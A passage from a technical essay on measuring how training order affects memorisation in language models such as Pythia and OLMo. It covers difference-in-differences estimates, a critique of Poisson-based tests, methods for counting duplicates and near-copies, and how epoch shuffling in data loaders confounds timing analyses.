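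Difference-in-differences makes a weaker sampling assumption than the plain difference, but it also requires a no-anticipation assumption, so neither set of assumptions is weaker overall. On text with many copies, difference-in-differences could be the more biased of the two.

Parallel trends can also fail in the example that motivates it. A model may learn the repeated licence early in the run and then have little left to gain on it, while it keeps improving on everything else. Suppose the model would have improved by 0.23 on the training texts without training on them, rather than by 0.20. The true effect is then 0.02, less than half of the estimate. The analyst can check for this by plotting the gap between the two groups at every checkpoint before step $g$. If the gap is already drifting before the model trains on the texts, there is no reason to expect the drift to stop afterwards.

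The choice of score matters too. Suppose the log-probabilities of two untrained groups rise in parallel, one from −2.40 to −2.20 and the other from −2.30 to −2.10. In probability, the first group gains 0.020 and the second 0.022, so the trends are no longer parallel. Random sampling avoids this problem because two samples from the same distribution match on every scale.

The main practical attraction of difference-in-differences is its precision. Let $\sigma^2$ be the variance of the scores, $\rho$ the correlation between a text's scores at the two checkpoints, and $n_g$ and $n_\infty$ the sizes of the two samples. If the variance and the correlation are the same in both groups, the formulas of Lesci and colleagues become

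$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat\tau^{\,\text{diff}}) = \sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{n_g} + \frac{1}{n_\infty}\right), \qquad \operatorname{Var}(\hat\tau^{\,\text{did}}) = 2(1-\rho)\,\sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{n_g} + \frac{1}{n_\infty}\right).$$

Difference-in-differences is more precise whenever $\rho$ exceeds one half, which it usually does, because a text that is hard to predict at one checkpoint is still hard to predict at the next. With 100 trained texts, 2,000 held-out texts, $\sigma = 0.5$ and $\rho = 0.99$, the standard error falls from 0.051 to 0.007, so an effect of 0.05 goes from about one standard error to about seven. The advantage probably disappears for texts from the very start of a run, because their "before" score comes from a model with random weights, for which all texts are about equally hard to predict.

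### How Lesci and colleagues measured memorisation in Pythia

Lesci and colleagues applied difference-in-differences to the Pythia models trained on the deduplicated Pile. Pythia has no official validation set, so they used the original Pile's, after its developers confirmed that no model had trained on it. Using deduplicated training data with a validation set from the original Pile is close to their example, so the plain difference would have been risky.

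They treated every 1,000 steps as one group because Pythia's evenly spaced checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart. They drew ten batches at random from each group and ten packed sequences at random from each batch, which gave the 14,300 training sequences mentioned earlier. They scored these and the 2,000 validation sequences by the log-probability of the whole sequence at 96 checkpoints, from step 0 to step 95,000, which keeps the study within the first epoch. They left out the 2.8-billion-parameter model because its checkpoints did not seem to match the published order. They used a bootstrap, which randomly reweights the data, to compute confidence intervals that hold jointly for all the groups and checkpoints.

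Grouping the texts changes what "instantaneous" means. When a checkpoint comes at the end of a group, the model was trained on each text in that group 0 to 999 steps earlier. The estimate leaves out whatever the model lost within the first few hundred steps.

The immediate gains shrank as the learning rate fell, and the most recent texts had the largest residual effect. The learning rate changes with the step, so it can influence the effect of timing, but assignment is still random because every text had the same chance of being used at a high rate. Persistent memorisation faded at first and levelled off about 25,000 steps after the model trained on the text. It was stronger in larger models, and the smallest model, with 70 million parameters, showed none.

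For many earlier groups, the residual effect was not statistically significant, and Lesci and colleagues conclude that the model had forgotten them. The evidence does not support so strong a conclusion, because the early texts could still have a small effect. Each estimate rests on 100 sequences, too few to detect correlations as small as those Kuditipudi and colleagues found.

### The Pythia test that found no effect of order

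A year earlier, Biderman and colleagues had reached the opposite conclusion using the recitation test, in which the model has to produce 32 tokens exactly. They ran the test on the 12-billion-parameter model, counted the memorised sequences in each batch of 512 and compared the counts with a Poisson distribution.

Biderman and colleagues checked how well a Poisson distribution fit their counts of memorised sequences with a Q-Q plot, which compares the quantiles of the observed counts with those of the fitted distribution. The points lay on a straight line for both the standard and the deduplicated model, which indicates a good fit. Biderman and colleagues inferred that memorised sequences were no denser at one end of training than at the other, and that a developer could not protect sensitive text by placing it at the start or the end. Lesci and colleagues, however, recommend placing such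 text early.

Either of the explanations that Lesci and colleagues offer, the metric or the statistical method, could account for much of the disagreement.

The results change when Lesci and colleagues repeat their analysis with coarser scores. One of these is the share of tokens that the model ranks first, given the correct text up to that point. This score is finer than exact recitation, but for the 410-million-parameter model it mostly fails to detect even instantaneous memorisation, which log-probability detects clearly.

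Recitation is also not always reproducible. In *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) sampled sequences from a published list of texts that Pythia models recite, and could not reproduce the recitation for 10 to 20 per cent of them. They attribute this to tiny numerical differences between computers. A slight effect of timing is easy to miss with a measure that changes with the hardware.

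### Why a Q-Q plot misses a drift

An invented example illustrates the statistical problem. Suppose that a run has 143,000 batches with an average of one memorised sequence per batch, and that the rate rises in a straight line from 0.9 at the start of the run to 1.1 at the end. The second half of the run then has about 75,100 memorised sequences and the first half about 67,900.

The variance of the pooled counts is the average rate plus the variance of the rate itself. A rate spread evenly between 0.9 and 1.1 has a variance of

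$$\frac{(1.1 - 0.9)^2}{12} = 0.0033,$$

so the variance of the counts rises from 1 to only 1.003. The expected numbers of batches hardly change:

| Memorised sequences in the batch | Batches, constant rate | Batches, drifting rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 52,607 | 52,694 |
| 1 | 52,607 | 52,519 |
| 2 | 26,303 | 26,260 |
| 3 | 8,768 | 8,782 |
| 4 or more | 2,715 | 2,745 |

The drift changes the number of batches with no memorised sequence by 87, but chance alone would change it by about 180 in either direction, so the drift would not be visible on a Q-Q plot. A formal test of whether the variance equals the mean would do little better, because its standard error of $\sqrt{2/143{,}000} = 0.0037$ is larger than the excess of 0.0033.

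Now regress the count on the training step. Rescale the step to a variable $u$ that runs from −1 to 1, so that the rate is $1 + 0.1u$. The variance of $u$ is one third, and the standard error of the slope is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{143{,}000 \times \tfrac{1}{3}}} = 0.0046.$$

The slope of 0.1 is therefore about 22 standard errors from zero. Both tests use the same data, but only the regression uses the order of the batches, and the question was about that order.

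One would expect a good Poisson fit with or without a drift of this size in Pythia's recitation rate, so the fit doesn't show whether the rate drifts. Regressing the original counts on the training step could settle the question.

### Later evidence on the dispute

Leybzon and Kervadec (2024), in *Learning, Forgetting, Remembering*, say that their results contradict the Poisson finding. They took about 1.2 million passages of 64 tokens from the training data of the first 7-billion-parameter OLMo and tested which ones the model could recite at each of 112 checkpoints. The number of recited passages rose quickly over the first fifth of the run and slowly after that. They found a weaker version of the same pattern in the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia. They tentatively advise developers to put sensitive text in the middle of training.

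But they recorded when the model could recite a passage, not when the passage appeared in training. In the notation above, they varied $c$ and ignored $g$. They say they could not find the order of the OLMo data. As training continues, a model can get better at reciting early and late text alike, even if a text's position makes no difference, so their curves neither confirm nor contradict Biderman and colleagues.

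One of Leybzon and Kervadec's numbers also suggests that much of the recited text was predictable. At step 5,000, about 1 per cent of the way through the run, OLMo already recited 3,096 of the 1.2 million sampled passages. A shuffled order would have reached only about 12,000 of them by then. If the model could recite only passages it had trained on, it had memorised about a quarter of those 12,000, compared with 2.2 per cent of the whole sample at the end of the run. More likely, many of the 3,096 were stock phrases that had appeared in other text it trained on. Leybzon and Kervadec write that their experiments cannot prove that training order causes anything, and they call for randomised ones.

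Kuditipudi and colleagues provide a much closer check. They hold the checkpoint fixed, vary the text's position in the training order, and find higher log-probabilities for later text in both Pythia and OLMo. This supports Lesci and colleagues' view that order matters. But the correlations between position and log-probability are so small that Biderman and colleagues may well have been right that, in practice, moving a text would not noticeably change the chance that the model recites it.

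Experiments in which researchers choose the timing themselves find an effect in the same direction. *Hubble* (2025) describes models trained with extra passages that the researchers inserted during chosen parts of the run. In four such runs, memory of passages inserted 256 times rose during the insertions, peaked when they ended and then decayed. In another comparison, models that received the passages only early in training did worse on memorisation tests than models that received them late. These experiments need no assumption about a shuffle, but they rely on heavy repetition, so they are better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size in text that occurs once.

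### Interference between texts

As mentioned earlier, every later batch changes what the model retains of the texts before it. The notation $Y_c(x; g)$ leaves out this spillover, an example of what statisticians call interference, where the treatment of one unit affects the outcome of another.

Eichin and colleagues measured it in Pythia by splitting each change in the loss on a text into the contributions of the individual training sequences. The contribution of one sequence is

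$$-\,\lVert \Phi \rVert \, \lVert u \rVert \, \cos(\Phi, u),$$

where $u$ is the change to the weights that the sequence causes (with the sign reversed, because training subtracts it) and $\Phi$ is the direction in which the loss on the text rises fastest, averaged over the update. If the cosine is positive, the sequence helps the model to predict the text. If it is negative, the sequence makes the model forget it.

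Eichin and colleagues compared memorised texts that occur more than five times in the training data with those that occur at most five times. For the frequent texts, the cosine with the rest of the training data turned negative at about step 256 and kept falling until the end. The model was constantly overwriting these texts, and Eichin and colleagues conclude that it retained them only because it kept meeting new copies. For the rare texts, the cosine stayed near zero whether or not the model had memorised them, so the result isn't merely due to the memorised group excluding texts that the model had overwritten.

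The evidence is limited. Each class had only 32 texts, and Eichin and colleagues had to simulate the updates at saved checkpoints because the Pythia release lacks some of the information needed to reconstruct the real ones. An average near zero is also compatible with a small loss at each step that adds up over tens of thousands of steps. Still, the evidence suggests that how much later training worsens the model's performance on a text depends on the kind of text.

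An effect of timing is specific to the order of the data in one training run. Suppose a poem comes at step 50,000 in two shuffles. In one, a long stretch of tax forms might follow it, and in the other, a collection by the same poet. The model may retain quite different amounts of the poem in the two cases. Strictly, the potential outcome is $Y_c(x; \pi)$, where $\pi$ is the order of the whole dataset. The notation $Y_c(x; g)$ is shorthand for its value when everything else stays as it was in the actual run.

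This affects how far an estimate carries over to other runs. All the texts in a batch are followed by the same later batches, so scoring more texts from one batch does not average out the influence of those later batches. Sampling from many batches does, which is a good reason to use ten batches per group, as Lesci and colleagues did. They also found that memorisation follows a closely similar pattern in the 12-billion-parameter and 410-million-parameter models. Since both models trained on the same texts in the same order, some of the similarity may come from that order. The PolyPythias models, with their ten shuffles, could be used to test how much.

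Interference is less of a problem when testing whether order had any effect. If a model's scores are independent of the training order, then no text's score depends on where any other text came, so a permutation test remains valid. The size of an effect is harder to interpret because it includes how the rest of this particular order affected the texts' scores.

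## Finding duplicated and near-duplicated text and adjusting for it

Shuffling gives each copy of a text a random place in the training order. But analysts often want a single date for a text with several copies, such as the step at which the model first or last trained on it. These dates, the first and last exposure, depend on the copy count, which is the number of times the text or a near-identical version occurs in the training order. The copy count depends on content. A software licence may have thousands of copies, while a personal essay usually has one. An analyst who compares texts by first or last exposure is therefore comparing different kinds of writing, however good the shuffle was.

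### First and last exposure

The shuffle scatters the copies of a text as it scatters the passages of a book, so the earlier formulas for a book's first and last steps apply here too. To see where they come from, measure position on a scale from 0 (the start of the run) to 1 (the end). In so large a dataset, the $k$ copies land almost independently of each other. The last exposure $L$ comes before position $t$ only if all of them do, so

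$$P(L \le t) = t^k, \qquad \text{density } k\,t^{k-1}, \qquad \mathbb{E}[L] = \int_0^1 t \cdot k\,t^{k-1}\,dt = \frac{k}{k+1}.$$

By symmetry, the mean first exposure is $1/(k+1)$. Over Pythia's 143,000 steps, the averages are:

| Copies | Mean first exposure | Mean last exposure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71,500 | 71,500 |
| 4 | 28,600 | 114,400 |
| 9 | 14,300 | 128,700 |

Dating duplicated text by its last exposure can create a false recency effect. Suppose a model scores every licence passage at −0.5 per token and every essay at −3.0, regardless of when it trained on them. The analyst samples 10,000 licence passages with nine copies each and 10,000 essays with one copy each, and dates them all by last exposure. The last tenth of the run then contains about 6,126 licence passages, because $1 - 0.9^9 = 0.6126$, and 1,000 essays, with an average score of −0.85. The first half contains about 20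 licence passages and 5,000 essays, with an average of −2.99. Late text appears to have an advantage of 2.14, all of which comes from the mix of texts. Dating by first exposure gives early text a false advantage of the same size.

The false effect disappears if the analyst keeps one row per copy and uses the step to which that copy was assigned, because licences then make up the same share of the rows at every step. The test by Kuditipudi and colleagues works this way, so its p-values are valid whatever the training data contains.

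Copies can still weaken such a comparison. Nine identical copies of a licence get the same score at a given checkpoint (apart from differences in context), and that score reflects all nine exposures. If only the most recent exposure mattered, moving one copy from the first step to the last would delay the expected last exposure by one ninth of the run. The measured effect of timing would therefore be smaller in heavily repeated text than in unique text, even if the model forgot both at the same rate.

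### Earlier copies of supposedly new text

Giving each copy its own row does not solve a second problem, which affects before-and-after comparisons. Take a copy at position $t$. Each of the other $k-1$ copies comes later with probability $1-t$, so the chance that at least one came earlier is

$$1 - (1-t)^{k-1}.$$

| Copies | Step 14,300 | Step 71,500 | Step 128,700 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
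| 2 | 10% | 50% | 90% |
| 4 | 27% | 88% | 99.9% |
| 9 | 57% | 99.6% | almost 100% |

The later a repeated text appears in training, the more likely the model has already trained on a copy of it. When it has, the text's score before its assignment step already includes the benefit of earlier copies, which violates the no-anticipation assumption.

For example, suppose that the first exposure to a text raises its score by 0.20 and each further exposure raises it by 0.05, at every point in the run and with no forgetting. For a text with four copies, the expected gain from a copy at position $t$ is

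$$0.05 + 0.15\,(1-t)^3,$$

which is 0.16 at step 14,300, 0.07 at step 71,500 and 0.05 at step 128,700. The analyst would conclude that the model learns less from each text as training goes on, although nothing about its learning has changed.

Later copies of a text distort estimates of how much the model retains from an earlier one. The change in score from just before a copy to the end of the run includes the effects of that copy and all later ones. For a text with $k$ copies, that is an average of $1 + (k-1)(1-t)$ copies, where $t$ is the fraction of the run completed before the copy. With four copies, the average is 3.7 for a copy at step 14,300 and 1.3 for one at step 128,700, so early text seems to have a larger lasting effect than it does. Duplicates can therefore hide a recency effect in a before-and-after comparison, even though they create one when the analyst dates texts by last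 exposure.

Lesci and colleagues chose the Pythia models trained on deduplicated text partly to avoid such spurious patterns. Any remaining near-copies would work against the recency effect they found at the end of the first epoch, so duplication is unlikely to explain that result. Duplication could explain part of the fall in immediate gains, which they link to the learning rate, but the two explanations predict different curves. After a short warm-up, Pythia's learning rate follows a cosine curve and falls slowly at first. For text with three or more copies, the contamination makes the gains fall fastest at the start. Repeating the analysis on text with only one copy would check this more directly.

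Duplicates can also contaminate the comparison group. If the analyst uses texts that the run has not reached by position $c$, the same formula gives the chance that a text with $k$ copies has an earlier copy, with $c$ in place of $t$. Using held-out text only partly avoids this problem. In *The Pile*, Gao, Biderman and colleagues (2021) removed from the training set any document that also occurs word for word in the held-out data, but they warn that duplicates may still be split across the two sets. When the run reaches a near-copy of a held-out text, the held-out text's score rises, and difference-in-differences wrongly subtracts that rise from the estimate.

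### Repetition built into the Pile

Much of the duplication in the standard Pile is deliberate. Its developers wanted models to train more on the sources they considered better, so they included those sources more than once in what counts as a single pass:

| Passes over the source | Sources |
|---|---|
| 3 | English Wikipedia |
| 2.5 | Project Gutenberg books |
| 2 | PubMed Central articles, PubMed abstracts, OpenWebText2, scientific preprints, Stack Exchange, patents and eight smaller sources |
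| 1.5 | Books3, court opinions, film subtitles, BookCorpus2 |
| 1 | Pile-CC (general web pages), GitHub code |

This enlarges the Pile from 825 to 1,254 gibibytes and makes the number of copies depend on the source. A Wikipedia article with three copies is last seen at step 107,250 on average, compared with step 71,500 for a web page with one copy. A sample dated by last exposure therefore contains more and more Wikipedia articles towards the end of the run.

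The table gives averages for whole sources. According to Gao and colleagues, the developers drew documents at random from the sources, weighting each source by its number of documents times the desired number of passes. If those draws were independent, about 5 per cent of Wikipedia articles would have no copies and 15 per cent would have one. If the software went through each source and then started again, nearly every article would have three. Analysts should therefore count the copies of each text rather than infer the number from its source.

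In *What's In My Big Data?*, Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) found that more than 60 per cent of the Pile's 210.6 million documents have at least one exact duplicate, which they attribute to this oversampling. The source sizes fit that explanation. Dividing each source's size by its average document length gives roughly 220 million documents, about a third of which come from the two sources that the Pile includes only once. *Datasheet for the Pile* (2022) puts one of these, Pile-CC, at about 55 million documents after deduplication.

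The weights probably also account for most of the text EleutherAI removed to make the deduplicated Pile. Undoing the deliberate repetition alone would leave about 220 billion tokens, close to the 207 billion in the deduplicated version. The second epoch of the deduplicated Pythia runs is a separate source of repetition, since it repeats the dataset as a whole.

A duplicate count must also come from the data the model trained on. *Zyda* (2024) describes a dataset that merges several public collections, and reports that roughly 90 million Pile documents have duplicates in the Pile or in the other collections. Only 35 per cent of those duplicates come from the Pile. The rest are irrelevant to a Pythia model, which never trained on the other collections.

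### Finding exact copies

The loader shuffles packed sequences, but the analyst has to find duplicates among the documents or short passages first, and then look up which packed sequences contain them. Searching for duplicates among the packed sequences themselves fails because the loader cuts each copy of a document at a different place, depending on what comes before it. Two copies of a court ruling can fill two sets of packed sequences without any two sequences being identical.

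Hashing is the method that takes the least computation. A hash function turns a document into a short code, and identical documents always get the same code. Elazar and colleagues used MD5, a common hash function. Sorting the codes or counting them in a table reveals every group of identical documents in one pass through the data. But a single different character, such as a changed date or an extra space, gives a completely different code, so hashing misses every near-copy. It also misses text shared by otherwise different documents, such as the same licence at the top of two code files.

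Developers can hash paragraphs as well as documents. The team that built Dolma, the training data for the first OLMo models, did this with Bloom filters, compact tables that record which hashes have already occurred. *Dolma* (2024) also reports that the team added C4, an existing collection of web pages, and removed further duplicates by running it through nearly all of their own web pipeline. Text can therefore contain copies even after an earlier team has cleaned it. Published counts of the near-copies left in Dolma and the newer OLMo mixes are hard to find, so a timing analysis of OLMo needs its own count.

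Passages repeated across different documents can be found with a suffix array, which lists every position in the dataset, sorted alphabetically by the text that starts there. Repeated passages end up next to each other, so comparing neighbours is enough to find them. *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (2021), which looked for duplicates in four English datasets, is the usual reference for this approach. Developers who follow it commonly remove repeated strings of 50 tokens or more.

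The method is feasible but needs a lot of computing resources. Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2024), in *Mosaic Memory*, applied it to the roughly 80 per cent of the Pile that has no copyright restrictions. Processing took about 96 hours on a machine with 96 processors, 500 gigabytes of memory and 5 terabytes of disk space.

An $n$-gram index is a related tool that lists where each string of $n$ consecutive tokens occurs. If $n$ is small, almost everything counts as a duplicate. In a count of 13-grams in the Pile's web pages, Gao and colleagues found the forum phrase "select the forum that you want to visit from the selection below" about 180,000 times, which is more than once per Pythia training step. If $n$ is large, a few scattered changes hide a copy. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* notes that some developers look for a shared string of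 50 characters and others for one of 8 tokens, and it recommends choosing a definition based on the consequences one cares about. In a timing analysis, the relevant consequence is whether training on one text changes the model's score on the other.

### Finding near-copies

MinHash finds documents that are similar without being identical. It first breaks each document into a set of short overlapping fragments, then estimates the Jaccard similarity of two sets $A$ and $B$, which is the number of fragments they share divided by the number of different fragments in either:

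$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}.$$

To estimate $J$, the program applies a random hash function to all the fragments and keeps only the smallest value from each document. The two documents' smallest values match with probability $J$, because every fragment in the combined set is equally likely to produce the minimum, and the values match exactly when a shared fragment produces it. The program repeats this with many hash functions and uses the fraction that match as its estimate. Locality-sensitive hashing then puts documents with matching values in the same bucket, so the program compares only documents that share a bucket. Gao and colleagues calculated that, without this step, comparing all the documents they wanted to check would have taken several hundred thousand years.

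The Pile's deduplication used ten hash functions and a similarity threshold of about 0.5. It marked 28 per cent of OpenWebText2 and 26 per cent of the Common Crawl pages as duplicates. It was not run on the whole Pile for lack of memory, so it didn't compare documents from different sources. The similarity estimate is also imprecise with only ten hash functions. When the true similarity is 0.5, its standard error is $\sqrt{0.5 \times 0.5 / 10} = 0.16$.

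For the deduplicated Pythia models, Biderman and colleagues applied MinHash to the Pile with a Jaccard similarity threshold of 0.87. Two documents of equal size that share a proportion $p$ of their fragments have a similarity of $p/(2-p)$, so they must share 93 per cent of their fragments to reach the threshold. Two documents that share 90 per cent have a similarity of only 0.82, and both stay in the data.

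Longer fragments make the test even stricter. If fragments are 13 words long and two documents differ in every thirteenth word, the documents have 92 per cent of their words in common, but every fragment contains a changed word, so the measured similarity is zero. MinHash also misses short passages shared by long documents. For example, two code files of 3,000 fragments each that share a 300-fragment licence have a similarity of only 0.05.

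Embedding methods compare documents by meaning. A pretrained model turns each document into a list of numbers, its embedding, and documents with similar embeddings count as duplicates. This can catch a paraphrase that shares few phrases with the original, but it can also group two different news reports about the same event. A short shared passage hardly affects the embedding of a long document. Evidence on what models memorise makes embeddings a poor first choice for timing analyses.

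### How much a near-copy counts

Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026), in *The mosaic memory of large language models*, measured how much near-copies add to memorisation. They generated sequences of 100 tokens and decided by coin flip which ones to add to a training set. With each added sequence, they included altered versions of it. They continued training four small existing models on this text, then tested how well the models' scores could distinguish the added sequences from the others. They repeated the experiment with different numbers of exact copies, which let them express the effect of one near-copy as a fraction $\rho$ of the effect of an exact copy.

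When the altered versions had 10 per cent of their tokens replaced, $\rho$ was between 0.60 and 0.65 in the two models at the ends of the range. With half the tokens replaced, it was still 0.13 to 0.19. Inserting one random token after every 20 left it at 0.83. For paraphrases by other language models, $\rho$ was only 0.13 to 0.34, and it was higher for those that kept more of the original wording. String-matching methods suit timing analyses better than embeddings do because the model's memory of a text seems to depend mainly on the exact tokens that the copies share.

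The usual 50-token search misses some influential copies. In the earlier experiment, Shilov and colleagues replaced only four of the 100 tokens, spread evenly along the sequence. The longest string that two versions shared then averaged 41 tokens, too short for the search to find. Yet a test for memorisation, on which guessing would score 0.5, gave 0.86, compared with 0.90 for ten exact copies and 0.59 for a single copy.

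Such copies are common in real data. The 2024 paper sampled 2,000 sequences that occur between 32 and 1,024 times in the unrestricted part of the Pile. Almost 30 per cent of them also had a near-copy with at most four changed tokens, and 10 per cent had more near-copies than exact copies. The true numbers are probably higher, because the search for near-copies covered only sequences that themselves occur at least twice. These percentages describe heavily repeated text, so they are weak evidence about a typical essay.

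For the 2026 paper, Shilov and colleagues examined SlimPajama, a collection from which MinHash had already removed near-identical documents. They found that each sequence with about 1,000 exact copies had some 4,000 further near-copies within 14 edits, and that more than 700,000 sequences had at least 1,000 exact copies. They extrapolated these numbers from a scan of 5 per cent of the data. Some near-copies come from Wikipedia articles on French communes that share a template and differ only in the name and a few facts.

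An analyst can use $\rho$ to calculate an effective copy count,

$$k_{\text{eff}} = 1 + \sum_i \rho_i,$$

where the sum runs over all the other copies and an exact copy has $\rho = 1$. If each of those 4,000 near-copies has a $\rho$ of at least 0.6, together they count for as much as 2,400 exact copies, more than the 1,000 that a search for identical strings would find. This is only a rough guide. The experiments used small models and far fewer copies of each sequence, and adding up the fractions assumes that the thousandth copy contributes as much as the second.

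### Keeping only single-copy text

The simplest adjustment is to analyse only text that occurs once in the training order. The model sees such text only at its assigned step, so no earlier copy can affect its "before" score. The shuffle makes early and late single-copy texts comparable without further modelling.

Analysts need to count copies in the full training order, including the parts they do not sample. Removing duplicates from the sample alone leaves one copy of a licence that the model trained on nine times. Dropping only the copies that have an earlier copy is also a mistake, because it brings back the confounding it was supposed to remove. This rule keeps a copy of a four-copy text with probability $(1-t)^3$, which is 73 per cent at step 14,300 and 0.1 per cent at step 128,700, so the early groups still contain boilerplate and the late groups contain almost none.

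Almost any packed sequence of 2,048 tokens contains some stock phrase, so requiring every phrase to be unique would exclude nearly all of them. A practical compromise is to divide each sequence into passages of 50 or 100 tokens, give the model the whole sequence as context, and average the scores of only the passages with no close copy elsewhere. The analyst should repeat the calculation with stricter and looser definitions of a close copy. If the estimated effect of timing keeps changing as the definition gets stricter, undetected copies are probably still affecting it.

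This approach narrows the conclusion. In the standard Pile, nearly all single-copy documents come from Pile-CC and GitHub, because the developers repeated the other sources. A result from this sample therefore describes the effect of timing on unique web pages and code, but not its effect on Wikipedia articles, licences or widely quoted facts. Even a single-copy sample from the deduplicated Pile leaves out the boilerplate that a model is most likely to recite.

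### Stratifying by copy count

The analyst can include repeated text by comparing texts only with others that have the same number of copies. Among texts with four copies, the time of last exposure has the same distribution for a licence as for a poem, so the early and late groups contain the same mix of content on average. The analyst estimates the effect separately for each copy count and then averages the estimates, using the same weights for early and late text.

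Few texts with many copies have their last exposure early in training. Out of 10,000 texts with nine copies, only about 20 have their last exposure in the first half of the run. When the last exposure is later, the other copies also come later on average. If the last of four copies comes at position 0.9 in the run, the other three fall at 0.45 on average, and if it comes at 0.5, they fall at 0.25. Comparing texts by their last exposure therefore measures the combined effect of a later set of exposures, rather than the effect of moving one copy.

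Errors in the copy count are harder to handle. If a search finds only four of a licence's nine copies, the licence ends up in the wrong group, and it will have a better "before" score than true four-copy texts. Comparing the average last exposure in each group with $k/(k+1)$ won't reveal this, because the last of the four found copies appears at 0.8 on average whether or not there are others. The comparison does help check whether the loader scattered the copies properly or kept some of them together.

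### Modelling every exposure

The third approach uses all the copies and all their dates. The analyst gives each text a total exposure at checkpoint $c$,

$$E_c(x) = \sum_{i:\,g_i \le c} \rho_i\, h(c - g_i),$$

where $g_i$ is the step of copy $i$, $\rho_i$ is its weight as a near-copy, and $h$ describes how the effect fades with time. A regression then relates the scores to this total. This makes the best use of the data, and it can answer questions about repetition itself, such as whether two recent exposures do more than five old ones.

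The total still depends on the copy count, so a plain regression would repeat the original mistake. Suppose $h$ is 1 for exposures in the last tenth of the run and 0 otherwise. A licence with nine exact copies then has an expected total of 0.9, and an essay that appears once has an expected total of 0.1. To correct for this, the analyst simulates many shuffles of the same texts and copies, computes each text's average total, and subtracts it from the actual total. The difference depends only on where the shuffle placed the copies. An essay that appears in the last tenth gets $1 - 0.1 = 0.9$, while a licence with one copy there gets $1 - 0.9 = 0.1$.

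This correction keeps the effect of repeated text's content from being mistaken for an effect of timing, but the model of exposure can still be wrong. The sum assumes that the effects of different copies add up, but the gain from each additional copy probably shrinks. The function $h$ and the weights $\rho_i$ are further assumptions. For most timing questions, the single-copy analysis is the better main result because it needs the fewest assumptions, and the stratified analysis can show whether the pattern extends to repeated text. Modelling every exposure justifies the additional assumptions mainly when the study is about repetition.

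## Handling data that the model saw in more than one epoch

A second epoch gives every text another place in the training order, much as a duplicate would. The number of duplicates depends on a text's content, so a licence has more copies than an essay, but a full second epoch repeats every text once. If the run ends partway through that epoch, chance decides which texts the model trains on again. Repeated epochs therefore don't have to confound timing with content. Depending on how the loader shuffled, they can still confound timing with the number of earlier exposures.

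### Separate and pooled shuffles

A data loader can shuffle each epoch separately, going through the whole dataset in one random order and then drawing a new order for the next epoch, so no document repeats until every document has appeared once. Alternatively, it can pool the epochs by listing every document once per planned epoch and shuffling the entire list.

Take the court ruling, recipe, licence and poem again, in a run that plans two epochs but stops after six of the eight places:

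- **Separate:** recipe, poem, ruling, licence, then poem, licence.
- **Pooled:** poem, ruling, poem, recipe, ruling, recipe.

The separate run has used every text at least once. The pooled run has used three texts twice and the licence never.

Developers disagree about whether this is a fault. *MMAP DATASET README*, which documents a loader with the same shuffling code as Megatron, gives a similar example with four items and warns that pooling can leave one of them undersampled. MindSpore, whose loader also follows Megatron's, describes the pooled shuffle as intentional and notes that one document may appear several times before another appears at all.

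### How often the model used each text

A Pythia run trains on 300 billion tokens, so it goes through the 207 billion tokens of the deduplicated Pile 1.45 times. For simplicity, we assume that the run never uses only part of a text.

With separate shuffles, the first epoch uses every text once and the remaining 0.45 of an epoch uses a random 45 per cent of them again. With a pooled shuffle, the loader lists two copies of everything, 414 billion tokens in all, and the run uses a fraction $q = 300/414 = 0.725$ of the list. In so large a dataset the two copies of a text land almost independently, so

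$$P(\text{unused}) = (1-q)^2, \qquad P(\text{once}) = 2q(1-q), \qquad P(\text{twice}) = q^2.$$

After the first 207 billion tokens, $q$ is one half.

| Times used | Separate, end of run | Pooled, after 207 billion tokens | Pooled, end of run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 25% | 8% |
| 1 | 55% | 50% | 40% |
| 2 | 45% | 25% | 52% |

Both procedures use each text an average of 1.45 times by the end of the run, so we cannot tell from the number of tokens which one the loader followed. If a loader pools $E$ epochs, the number of times it uses each text follows a binomial distribution with $E$ trials and probability $q$.

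For long documents, the percentages apply to passages rather than to the whole document. With separate shuffles, each passage of a book that fills 49 packed sequences would have a 45 per cent chance of being repeated by the end of the run, so about 22 sequences' worth of its text would be repeated.

The two procedures differ most in how much of the incoming text the model has already trained on. With separate shuffles, that share jumps from nothing to everything when the first epoch ends. At 2.1 million tokens per step, this happens near step 98,700. With a pooled shuffle, the share rises in a straight line from the start:

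| Training step | Already used, separate | Already used, pooled |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0% | 5% |
| 50,000 | 0% | 25% |
| 95,000 | 0% | 48% |
| 100,000 | 100% | 51% |
| 143,000 | 100% | 72% |

### Which procedure did Pythia use?

Published analyses assume that training divides into separate epochs. Lesci and colleagues treat the first epoch as ending at step 95,000 and call the final 48,000 steps the second half-epoch. Kuditipudi and colleagues describe the data as independently shuffled for each epoch and test the two epochs' orders separately.

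The code suggests otherwise, because the 2024 copy of EleutherAI's loader shuffles the documents of all planned epochs as one list. It does the same with the packed sequences and has no setting to keep epochs separate.

Megatron-LM's developers later added an option that shuffles the last epoch's documents and sequences separately and puts them at the end if the run will use less than 80 per cent of that epoch. Pythia used 45 per cent of its last epoch, so this rule would have separated its two epochs. In a run of three or more epochs, the rule separates only the last one. The earlier epochs are still shuffled together, so each text appears the right number of times but not at even intervals.

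EleutherAI trained Pythia with older code than the 2024 copy. The loader lacked the option in 2024 and probably lacked it earlier too, since developers add options more often than they remove them. Pooling is therefore more likely, judging from the code alone, but the version used for Pythia may have differed.

The p-values for individual epochs don't show whether the loader pooled the copies before shuffling. For the 12-billion-parameter deduplicated model, Kuditipudi and colleagues report $10^{-233}$ for the first epoch's order and $10^{-23}$ for the second's. If the loader had pooled the copies, each part of the run would still be in random order, and a recency effect would still produce a correlation in both. The p-value for the whole order, $10^{-158}$, is oddly weaker than the one for the first epoch alone. If later text always scored better, the same number of passages spread over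 the whole run should give a stronger correlation, however the loader shuffled.

In issue 144 of the Pythia repository, pietrolesci asked how to identify the repeated half-epoch. Ecosyste.ms still listed the issue as open in late 2024, and the evidence above doesn't answer the question. An analyst should therefore check before assuming a boundary at step 95,000 or 98,700.

### Checks that would settle it

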